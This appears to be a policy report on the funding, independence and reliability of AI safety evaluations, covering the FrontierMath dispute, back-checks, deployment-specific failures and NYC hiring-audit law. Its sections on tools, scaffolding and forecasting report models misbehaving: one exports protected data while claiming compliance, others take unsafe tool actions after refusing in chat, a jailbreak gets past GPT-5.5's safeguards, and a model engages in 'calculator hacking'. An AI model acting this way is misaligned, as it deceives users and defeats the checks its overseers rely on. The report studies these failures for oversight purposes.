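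Owners can also influence an evaluator's findings. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) covers 2001 to 2010, when two shareholders held about 23.5% of Moody's. Compared with S&P, Moody's gave more favorable ratings to companies in which those two shareholders had important investments. Paying testers from a pooled fund wouldn't remove this kind of conflict, or social ties like METR's.

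### Who funds evaluations of frontier models

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and its test results. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 from outside, or roughly two per card.

The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some get money from developers whose models they help evaluate. Their funding comes from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is more concentrated than chance would explain. An evaluator that offended one of these funders would have few alternatives. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) mentions rules on pay and recusal that evaluators have proposed, but these wouldn't give evaluators more funders to choose from.

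The mapping relies on what evaluators and funders disclose, so it misses undisclosed funding. Because it counts evaluations, it gives a quick benchmark run the same weight as a month-long investigation. More importantly, it doesn't compare what developer-funded evaluators and other evaluators found on the same model. It shows that the conditions for biased reporting exist, but not that any evaluator's reporting was biased.

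### The FrontierMath dispute

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI uses to test AI models. It measures models' abilities rather than their safety, but the dispute over it is the best-documented case of a developer's funding complicating an outside test.

Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024, and many people assumed that no AI company could see the problems. On December 20, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that the model had solved about 25% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than about 2%. That day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. In January 2025, a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, objected that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. The Decoder's article *OpenAI quietly funded independent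 math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that more than 60 mathematicians had contributed, under agreements to keep the problems confidential.

Epoch AI then explained the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It said OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had the problems and their solutions, except for 50 problems whose solutions Epoch would withhold. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to publicly disclose OpenAI's involvement. But Epoch could have told the mathematicians from the start that an AI company was paying, because the contract did not prevent it.

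Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted in a reply to the post that the institute should have negotiated harder for openness. Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Some readers wanted this in writing, but a contributor replied that even a written promise would be hard to check. Others pointed out that OpenAI could benefit without training on the problems, by testing many experimental versions of a model on them and keeping the changes that raised the score.

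The 50 reserved problems were meant to settle such doubts, but Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said in January that the set was still in development. Glazer personally believed OpenAI's score was legitimate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had run its own test. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, described the arrangement as a secret payment that bought privileged access.

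*OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch published its own results on April 18, in which the public version of o3 scored around 10%. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, the gap likely arose because OpenAI's 25% came from a version that used more computing power. The low score therefore isn't evidence that OpenAI cheated. Publishing it does count in Epoch's favor, because the result was disappointing for Epoch's own funder.

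There is no sign that OpenAI's funding changed any score Epoch reported. But it gave OpenAI ownership of the problems, a chance to practice on them that competitors didn't have, and a say over when the public learned about the deal. Checking only whether a tester reports its scores honestly would miss these advantages.

Epoch says it approached several potential funders and took the money because a benchmark of this kind is expensive. One reader of the LessWrong post estimated from Epoch's job advertisements that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million. One large developer's yearly contribution to the pooled fund proposed in Tech Policy Press would be several times that amount.

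Epoch AI has since tightened its rules. In *Support Us*, it promises to disclose all industry sponsorship of its research and any agreements on data access. It also discloses that it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, which gives it a small stake in the industry's success.

### How to back-check an AI test

Epoch AI also compared the self-reported scores of eight developers' models on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, with its own runs of the same test. None of the differences was statistically significant. For example, GPT-5's reported score was 85.7%, and Epoch measured 84.5%.

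Each comparison could have missed an exaggeration of about four to six points, and Epoch checked only one model per developer. Mistral's score came from an outside tester whose result the company endorsed. Of the other seven reported scores, six were higher than Epoch's, but the average excess was only about one point, which chance could easily explain. This is good evidence that developers don't grossly inflate their scores on a test that anyone can repeat, but we can infer little from it about safety tests that only the developer can run.

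Pollution is also easier to remeasure than most AI harms. The back-checkers in Gujarat used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, and the law set the pollution limit. To repeat a test of a bank's chatbot, a second tester would need the same version, but the developer or the bank may have changed the chatbot within a month.

The bank should therefore save everything it controls on the day of the test, including the instructions, documents, filters and settings. It usually can't save the model, so its contract should require the developer to keep the tested version available for a fixed period, perhaps six months. The first tester should keep every question, every answer and the grading rules.

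The second tester can regrade the saved answers to detect lenient marking, and ask the same questions again to check whether the first tester left out bad answers. Neither check would expose a test that was too easy, so the second tester should also write some new questions. Gujarat's back-checkers didn't have this problem, because the regulator told auditors what to measure.

Chance makes a single back-check hard to interpret. Suppose the first tester reports four failures in 400 conversations, and the second finds 12 in another 400. Two honest testers would get a gap that large about one time in twenty. A pattern over many tests is much more informative. If ten back-checks of the same tester all found more failures than it had reported, the odds of that happening by luck would be about one in a thousand. With a back-check rate of 20%, as in Gujarat, a tester who slanted ten reports would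 have an 89% chance of having at least one of them rechecked (1 − 0.8^10).

Some harms have no agreed measure, so two honest testers may disagree about whether a chatbot unfairly pressured a customer to take out a loan. Before anyone treats such a disagreement as a sign of bias, several graders with no stake in the result should mark the same answers to show how much honest people differ. The problem is worse for catastrophic risk from frontier models, because a second tester can check whether a model completed a hacking task but can't measure the chance of a disaster.

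*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* adds useful rules for licensed testers. Part of the testing money would go into a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the funders nor the original tester could veto. An oversight body would review a random sample of evaluations, plus those that had high stakes or drew credible complaints. A tester whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the analysis or the tests at its own expense. The paper also opposes paying testers more for finding more failures, which would reward exaggeration. Gujarat's bonus avoided this problem by rewarding agreement with the back-check.

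Randomly assigning testers should be easier for applications than for frontier models, which few firms can test. Frontier testers also need time to learn how a developer works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when getting to know a client takes a lot of effort.

A government program like Singapore's pilot could provide evidence from AI testing, so that we don't have to keep relying on pollution audits. It could assign testers at random to half of its deployers, pay those testers from a pool, and back-check both halves. Singapore's 17 applications would be far too few, since even 473 plants weren't enough to separate the effects of each part of the Gujarat package. A few hundred chatbots would probably be enough to show whether the package as a whole works for AI.

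### When the deployer pays

A bank that pays for a test of its supplier's product is in a similar position to a clothing brand that pays to inspect a factory. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill analyzed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Auditors found fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't observe, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment. But it agrees with the evidence from Gujarat and the bond market, and it supports having deployers pay for tests of what they buy.

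Auditors also found fewer violations at factories they had visited before. Some factories may have fixed their problems after the first visit, but familiarity may also have made auditors less critical. A bank that uses the same tester every year should occasionally try another.

Buyers sometimes prefer inflated ratings, however. In *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, Fazeli (2020) found that Egan-Jones, a rating agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors want the extra income from risky bonds, but regulations make them hold more capital against bonds with low ratings. A generous rating lets them earn that income without holding the extra capital. Fazeli concludes that regulations based on ratings encourage inflated ratings, whoever pays for them.

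A bank could easily end up in the same position. If it commissions a test to choose between two suppliers, it wants to know which chatbot is worse. Once it has chosen one and spent a year building the service, it may mainly want a report that satisfies its board, its insurer and its regulator. The more weight they give to a pass, the more the bank will want one. If a mistaken pass would mostly hurt customers, that risk does little to offset the bank's incentive. And if the report stays private, the tester's public reputation can't suffer.

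The bank can reduce this problem by having its internal auditors, not the project team, handle the contract. The auditors could hire the tester before anyone sets a launch date, for a flat fee paid even if the chatbot fails. Each year, the insurer or regulator could choose a few of the bank's reports at random and have a second tester repeat the work.

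## Do a developer's test results hold in a customer's own use?

A developer's honest test report can still mislead a bank if the model behaves differently in the bank's chatbot than it did in the tests. If the results carry over, the bank can rely on the report and save the cost of its own tests. Otherwise, it needs a test of the whole system. This question mainly concerns applications, though some of the evidence comes from frontier testing.

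Rankings and failure rates from a developer's tests may not carry over equally well to a customer's own use. The model that does best in the developer's tests may also do best in a bank's chatbot, which would help the bank choose a supplier. But to decide whether to launch the chatbot, the bank needs to know how often it will fail, and the evidence that failure rates carry over is much weaker.

### Answering from company documents

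Many company chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches the company's documents for passages related to the customer's question and gives them to the model to answer from. This usually makes answers more accurate. However, developers mostly train models to refuse harmful requests that arrive without accompanying documents, and a request to summarize sources looks quite different.

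*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), a study from the financial data company Bloomberg, tested 11 models on 5,592 harmful questions. Each model answered with and without five passages from English Wikipedia, and a separate AI model judged whether the answers were safe. Eight of the 11 behaved markedly differently with the passages, mostly for the worse. Llama-3-8B, a small model, gave unsafe answers 0.3% of the time without the passages and 9.2% of the time with them.

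Harmful passages explain little of this. Only 5.3% of the searches returned any passage that contained a harmful answer, and about 82% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers came after safe passages. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for six of the models:

| Model | No passages | Safe passages | At least one unsafe passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% |
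| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Zephyr | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Giving models a single passage was enough to change their behavior. They sometimes used harmless information in harmful ways. One model turned a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. Models also added harmful information from their own knowledge, even when told to use only the passages.

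When models were given documents to answer from, their safety ranking held up better than their rates of unsafe answers. An and colleagues concluded that the safest model without documents will probably be the safest with them, and the rank correlation between the two rankings is about 0.83, where 1 would mean the same order. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-2-7B had the same score without documents, and with safe documents Llama-2-7B gave unsafe answers 11 times as often. Gemma-7B did well partly because it was poor at answering questions, refusing 22% of harmless ones even though the answer was in the documents.

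A follow-up on newer models, *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), confirmed only part of this. It tested five open models on 346 harmful questions and controlled which passages each model received. When a passage contained the harmful answer, every model became less safe. Ministral, for example, gave the correct harmful answer to 91% of the questions, up from 26% without passages. When the passages were on the same topic but lacked the answer, three models were about as safe as they were without passages, or safer, while one was slightly less safe and Qwen was clearly less safe. Unrelated passages made every model safer, partly because the models replied that they couldn't find the information.

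Qwen also shows that rankings can fail. It was the third safest of the five without documents, and the least safe with relevant ones.

A bank's documents are unlikely to explain how to make a bomb, but a fraudster can use a staff manual on spotting fraud to learn what to avoid. The bank should test the chatbot with its real documents and remove any that customers don't need. The risk may be lower for ordinary customers. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) found that a single retrieved document weakened safety on harmful prompts, but retrieval made no significant difference on 250 harmless ones.

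### Financial rules and local law

Local law can make an answer that is safe for one customer unsafe for another, even when both use the same model. In the US, an investment adviser must always serve the client's best interest, while a broker owes large institutional clients a less strict duty. The same recommendation could therefore be acceptable from the broker but a breach of duty from the adviser. A developer that tests its model without knowing who will use it can't mark that recommendation correctly.

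*Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025), also from Bloomberg, tests whether general safety filters catch problems of this kind. It lists 14 categories of risk for investment firms and their technology suppliers, such as market abuse, leaks of confidential information and biased financial advice. Two of the categories are placeholders for the local law and the particular product. In four exercises, participants tried to make financial question-answering systems misbehave, producing 10,400 inputs, of which annotators labeled 5,898 unsafe.

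Four open filters in their standard settings caught between 7% and 22% of the unsafe inputs, and between 1% and 12% of the unsafe outputs. Almost none of the set-ups flagged "Should I buy SPY today?", a request for advice about a stock fund. Adding Bloomberg's categories to the filters' instructions helped one of them, Google's ShieldGemma, catch 35% of the unsafe inputs. But it then also flagged 33% of 649 ordinary business questions, up from none, which would make it hard for a bank to use.

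The developers of these filters didn't design them for finance, so the low totals are partly unfair. The filters' results on subjects they were meant to cover, such as violence, weapons and self-harm, are a better test. Llama Guard 3 had scored 0.94 on its developer's test data, using a measure that combines how many unsafe inputs a filter catches with how many of the inputs it flags are actually unsafe. It scored 0.34 on Bloomberg's examples of similar subjects. Gehrmann and colleagues accept that the definitions differed somewhat, but they don't think this explains most of the drop.

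Bloomberg sells software to financial firms, so it benefits if buyers think general tools are inadequate. The study also leaves out retail banks and insurers, and newer filters may do better. The study is still good evidence that a filter's published score can greatly overstate how well it works for a specialized business.

Even a test built from legal texts may not fully show how a model will behave in a customer's own use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that AIR 2024, a benchmark based on regulations, still tests models alone and one message at a time. A model could do well on it and still break the law when used in a chatbot with access to customer records.

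### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a model further on a company's own examples. This teaches the model to answer questions in the company's field, but it can also make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which as few as 100 harmless examples severely damaged a model's safety. Screening the training data for toxic content would not flag these examples.

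The clearest recent evidence comes from health care. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, compared two medical models with the general models they were made from. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger one. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that between 33% and 38% of attacks in three safety benchmarks succeeded against a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on medical exam questions. That paper proposes a remedy, so its authors had a reason to look for a case where the damage was large.

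Fine-tuning can make a model more or less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that medical fine-tuning made one family of models consistently safer and three others less safe. A hospital that uses a fine-tuned model therefore has to test it again, because subtracting a few points from the developer's score won't reliably account for the change.

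The retest should use the customers' language. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a small Google model that complied with four times as many adversarial prompts in Portuguese after harmless training in that language. Most of these studies used small open models, and it is less clear how much safety a leading commercial model would lose.

### Tools, permissions and instructions

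A chatbot with access to a bank's systems can do harm by acting as well as by talking. Developers have trained and tested refusals mostly in text, but a model that refuses in words may still carry out the request.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six frontier models by giving them simulated tools in finance, law, pharmaceuticals and three other regulated fields, then asking them to do things they shouldn't. In one case, a model queried and exported protected data while telling the user that it had to follow data protection rules.

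The wording of the deployer's instructions made a large difference. With neutral instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden actions in 31% of runs. Adding a few sentences asking it to check that each action was authorized raised this to 73%, while adding a few encouraging it to use its tools lowered it to 16%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 varied less, between 74% and 95%. The deployer writes these instructions, so the developer's score can't reflect their effect.

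These figures probably overstate the danger in ordinary use. Most of the requests used a jailbreak, and in four of the six fields the test counted any use of a tool that reached sensitive data as forbidden. Much of Claude's lead came from using tools less often. When the models did use a tool under neutral instructions, each of the six avoided forbidden actions in only 11% to 24% of runs.

Cartagena and Teixeira also tried software that blocked forbidden actions. The models still attempted these actions about as often, but less private data leaked. A bank should therefore limit what its chatbot can do through permissions in its own systems, rather than rely on the model to refuse.

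Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open models the same harmful requests in plain chat and again with tools. Between 10% and 52% of the requests a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe action once it had tools. In four of the five models, an internal signal associated with refusal became weaker when tools were available. Restoring the signal prevented only some of the unsafe actions, mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all, so the weaker signal only partly explains them.

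The best evidence that results carry over is *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026). Gringras ran four safety benchmarks on six leading models, first directly and then inside three kinds of software that organize a model's work, and scored 60,112 answers in all. Two of the three changed the average safety score by less than two percentage points. The third, which splits a task into parts for several copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points. Much of that drop seems to have come from the test's format, because the software removed the multiple-choice options from most of the parts. Switching the same questions between multiple choice and free answers by itself changed scores by about 5 to 20 points.

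This is reassuring about the average, but a bank uses one model, and individual models' scores moved in opposite directions. With the task-splitting software, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test.

OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 supports the same conclusion for frontier tests. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better in long simulated hacking tasks when the harness around the model preserved important details as the record of the task grew. Similarly, when the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, it built a harness that reused one jailbreak throughout a conversation, and the jailbreak worked on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied.

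Fathom compares testing a model in isolation to "crash-testing the engine, not the car". OpenAI distinguishes between tests that compare models, tests that look for the most a model can do, and tests that measure how well safeguards resist attack. A standard harness is good for comparing models but may not show all that a given model can do. If performance is still rising when the budget runs out, the score is only a lower limit on the model's ability.

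But the playbook explicitly leaves open how outsiders should test a model's tendency to misbehave, which is closer to what a bank wants to know. It shows that the set-up can change a result, but not how much a bank's own set-up would change the number of bad answers its customers get.

### Other languages

A model that learned to refuse mostly from English examples may fail to recognize a harmful request in another language. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful prompts in English, but it gave unsafe answers to 35 of the 375 translations of those prompts (9.3%) into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog.

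Newer models have improved most in how consistently safe they are across languages. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated MultiJail, an older test that had found large differences between languages, on 13 models from 2025 and 2026. For all the frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the gap between widely used languages and those with little training data was within one percentage point. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data.

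The improvement hasn't reached every model. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect safety scores both in English and across four languages. Google's cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 across all four, which works out to about 0.49 in the other three. A bank can probably rely on a leading model's English refusals more than it could have two years ago, but if it uses a cheaper model, it should test every language its customers use.

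The bank should test its filters in those languages too. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) found that filters did best in English and that their English scores were a misleading guide to their performance in African languages. A good model behind a weak filter may still refuse the worst requests, but the bank would lose its second line of defense. None of these studies checks whether a chatbot explains an overdraft fee as accurately in Tagalog as in English.

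### Long conversations and stored memory

Many safety tests consist of one question and one answer. A customer can rephrase a request, add reasons or approach it gradually, and a model that refused at first may then comply. Commercial models seem to do fairly well in short conversations. In *JMedEthicBench*, many of them kept nearly the same safety scores over three turns of pressure, while the scores of several specialized medical models had fallen below 4.0 by the third turn.

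Three turns is a short conversation, and an AI agent may work for hours. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when the company let some of its staff use a model trained for long tasks, the model failed in new ways that existing tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access. Tests that missed these problems before the developer's own staff used the model could easily miss others that arise when a customer uses it.

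Some agents also store notes on past tasks and reuse them. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that even harmless notes can turn a safe response into an unsafe one, because the notes mostly record how to get things done. For example, an agent that has learned to light a stove may light one when it shouldn't. A test at launch, when the memory is empty, would miss this.

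### How well general scores predict behavior in use

General tests are best at identifying very safe and very unsafe models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, paired the questions from each of five popular benchmarks with the scoring method from each, then ranked 13 open models under the different combinations. One of Google's models was always among the three safest, and two models deliberately altered to remove their refusals were always among the four least safe. The ranks of specialized models varied the most. A finance model's rank varied by nine places, so a bank choosing between such models could get very different answers depending on the combination it used.

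The failure rates were much less stable than the top and bottom of the ranking. One benchmark's scoring method marked 97% of the answers to its own questions as unsafe, while another's marked about 12% of the same answers. Benchmarks also agreed more on concrete harms such as fraud than on privacy, which matters a great deal to a bank.

People who build safety benchmarks seem to know the benchmarks' limits. In interviews for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), those who worked in industry said their companies didn't include published benchmarks in the safety tests they used to make important decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark performance doesn't reliably predict real-world behavior.

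The closest thing to a direct test comes from the developer OpenAI, whose researchers could compare their forecasts with what its models later did in ChatGPT. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), they took real conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply. They then counted 20 kinds of misbehavior in those replies and, after release, in real use. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

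They compared this method with one of OpenAI's usual safety tests, which consists of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. When the rate of a misbehavior changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The usual test was right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because OpenAI designed those prompts to stress models, not to forecast how often they misbehave. But a bank reading the scores in a safety report might well take them as a forecast.

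For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were no better on average than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. Its worst forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for a kind of cheating called calculator hacking, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated set-up and the real one, which is the same problem a bank faces when it reads a developer's report.

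The study excluded business accounts, customers who build their own products on OpenAI's models, and conversations with attached files. So it shows that OpenAI can sometimes predict behavior in its own consumer product, but not that its forecasts hold for a business customer such as a bank. A bank could use the same method before switching to a new model, by running a sample of its past conversations through the model, with names removed, and comparing the new replies with the old ones.

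A bank launching its first chatbot has no private records of customers' conversations with it. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) considers using public collections of conversations instead. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts for ChatGPT based on one such collection were weaker than those based on private conversations, but still useful. Public chats would be a poorer guide for a bank, because its customers ask about overdrafts and lost cards.

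### A study that could settle the question

Even if general tests predict poorly, customized tests may not predict well. Most of the studies above compare one laboratory test with another, and none checks whether the results of customized tests hold in a customer's own use. To compare the two kinds of test fairly, researchers would have to score the same systems on both and then see how those systems performed in use.

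A government program could recruit 60 deployers, ten for each of six models. Before launch, researchers would record the developer's published safety scores, the model's score on a shared test and the finished system's score on a customized test. Over the next six months, they would collect 2,000 random conversations from each deployer. An AI judge would do most of the grading and people would check a sample, all without knowing the test scores. If a system failed in 20 of its 2,000 conversations, its true failure rate would probably lie between about 0.65% and 1.5%, which is precise enough to separate good systems from bad ones.

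The most informative comparison would be between deployers that use the same model. If all ten had similar failure rates, a score for the model alone might be enough. If the rates ranged from 0.2% to 4%, no single score could have predicted them all, and the researchers could check whether the customized tests had identified the worst systems.

Deployers would fix the faults that the customized tests found, which would make accurate tests look like false alarms. The researchers should therefore test the version that each deployer launched, using cases the deployer hadn't seen. They would also need complaints and incident reports, because 2,000 conversations could easily include no example of a rare but serious failure, such as a chatbot giving one customer's account details to another.

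## Can tests chosen by the client be trusted?

A customized test may fit a bank's chatbot better than a developer's general test, but a client that chooses the test can choose one its product will pass. This is the main objection to customization, and it applies even when the tester is honest and competent. The best evidence on this comes from the software that employers in New York City use to screen job candidates.

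The objection to client-chosen tests is stronger when people other than the client will rely on the result. A bank that wants to know whether its chatbot is ready can choose its own test, as long as it doesn't fool itself. If customers, courts or regulators will rely on the result, the bank shouldn't control what the test covers, what counts as a pass or which results are disclosed.

### Three ways to arrange a pass

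A client can choose a scope so narrow that the report misses an important problem, even though every figure in it is true. For example, a bank might test its chatbot on opening hours and lost cards but not on overdraft fees, which cause most of the complaints.

The client can also set a low pass mark. If the bank requires the chatbot to answer 80% of fee questions correctly and it answers 84% correctly, the bank can announce that the chatbot passed an independent test, even though about one answer in six was wrong.

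Finally, the client can run several tests and report only one. Suppose a product has a 50% chance of passing each of five independent tests. It will fail all five about 3% of the time (0.5⁵), so the client will have at least one pass to report about 97% of the time.

As with a developer that sounds out several IVOs, the real figure would usually be lower, because tests of one product tend to reveal the same faults. But repeated testing can still make a lucky pass much more likely. Suppose the bank allows a failure rate of 2% and the chatbot's true rate is 3%. In a test of 200 random questions, the chatbot would pass, with four failures or fewer, about 28% of the time. If the bank runs five such tests with new questions each time, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 81%. If the bank had to count all 1,000 questions together, the chance of a pass would be about 3%.

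A well-meaning project team that blames each failure on a flaw in the test, fixes the flaw and stops testing once the system passes will get much the same result as a team that sets out to deceive.

### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. It took effect in July 2023 and covers software that substantially helps employers decide whom to hire or promote, or that makes the decision for them. Every year, the employer must hire an independent auditor, who cannot have a financial stake in the company or in the outcome. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the software.

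The auditor compares how the software treats candidates by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and the software advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, and dividing the lower by the higher gives women an "impact ratio" of 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule.

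For software that scores candidates, the auditor instead compares what share of each group scores above the median. This can hide a problem, because few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose 550 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women score above the median, for a ratio of 0.82. If the employer interviews only the top 200, of whom 120 are men and 80 are women, the ratio falls to 0.67.

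The law leaves employers a great deal of discretion. It applies only if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including those reached by people. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each judges for itself whether the law applies. The employer also chooses the auditor and may pool its data with data from other employers that use the same software. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability.

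Most importantly, the law sets no pass mark. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* lets people report an employer that skipped the audit, didn't post the summary or didn't notify candidates, but it doesn't list a bad audit result as a reason to report one.

### What employers published

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits as a determined job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Wright and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that 18 of the 391 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit, or about 5%.

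The other 95% didn't necessarily break the law, since some may not have used such software and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Outsiders can't tell these employers from the ones that ignored the law, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used such software elsewhere but had chosen not to use it for New York jobs, so the law changed some behavior.

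Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Yet in interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many, and perhaps most, of the tools on the market violate that rule. Several audit firms also had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it.

Employers had a good legal reason to hold back bad results. A low ratio on a company's website could help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination, while the fine for not posting it was uncertain and fairly small. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the software in the city. Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers published selectively, but their evidence is what we would expect if many did.

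Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every public audit and had found 116 by November 2024, from about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some employers or auditors had overwritten an old audit by posting a new one at the same web address. Many audits also lacked data on candidates' race or sex, and the researchers show that the missing data could often turn an apparent pass into a violation.

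Suppose, for example, that software advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the women's rate is 0.9 times the men's. Another 100 candidates don't state their sex. If half of them are women, and the software advances 10 of those 50 women and 25 of the 50 men, the true ratio across all candidates is about 0.73. An auditor who counts only candidates who stated their sex will report 0.9.

### How an average can hide discrimination

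Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) show in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* how much the scope of an audit can matter. They studied about 4 million applications that software from one company, pymetrics, screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The software scored candidates on how they played online games. Pymetrics supplied the data but could not edit or veto the research.

Across all jobs, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.90. This meets the four-fifths rule and agrees with an earlier analysis by pymetrics' own researchers. But US guidelines call for assessing discrimination one job at a time. By that measure, about 11% of the positions with enough data showed an adverse impact on Black applicants, even after a correction for the large number of comparisons. About 26% of all applications from Black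 candidates went to positions with an adverse impact.

In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, gives the hypothetical example of software that favors a group for warehouse jobs and disfavors it for finance jobs. The two errors would cancel out in the average, but members of the group who applied for finance jobs would still be at a disadvantage.

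An earlier outside study, which pymetrics funded, inspected seven of the company's models and found that pymetrics constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Even if that finding is correct, it is little evidence of how real applicants fared across more than 1,700 positions. The later study's figures are uncertain too, because about 60% of its applicants gave no race. But that study is strong evidence that a client could turn a failure into a pass by choosing the level at which the auditor adds up the results.

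### Enforcement and the position now

A weak audit law might still work if the regulator checked the audits carefully, but New York's regulator, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, relied mainly on complaints. Its commissioner at the time told the city council in June 2025 that the agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or labor management" and had received no new resources for the law when the city passed it (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

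The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the agency had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits.

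The agency had also received only two complaints about hiring software in that period (Hoodline, 2026). The low number was poor evidence that employers were obeying the law. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring software never reached the agency. Candidates also can't easily complain about software they don't know an employer is using.

Enforcement will probably get stricter. The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the software. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and the agency now has more money, more staff and a research division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) advised companies to list their automated hiring tools before the agency contacts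 them. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

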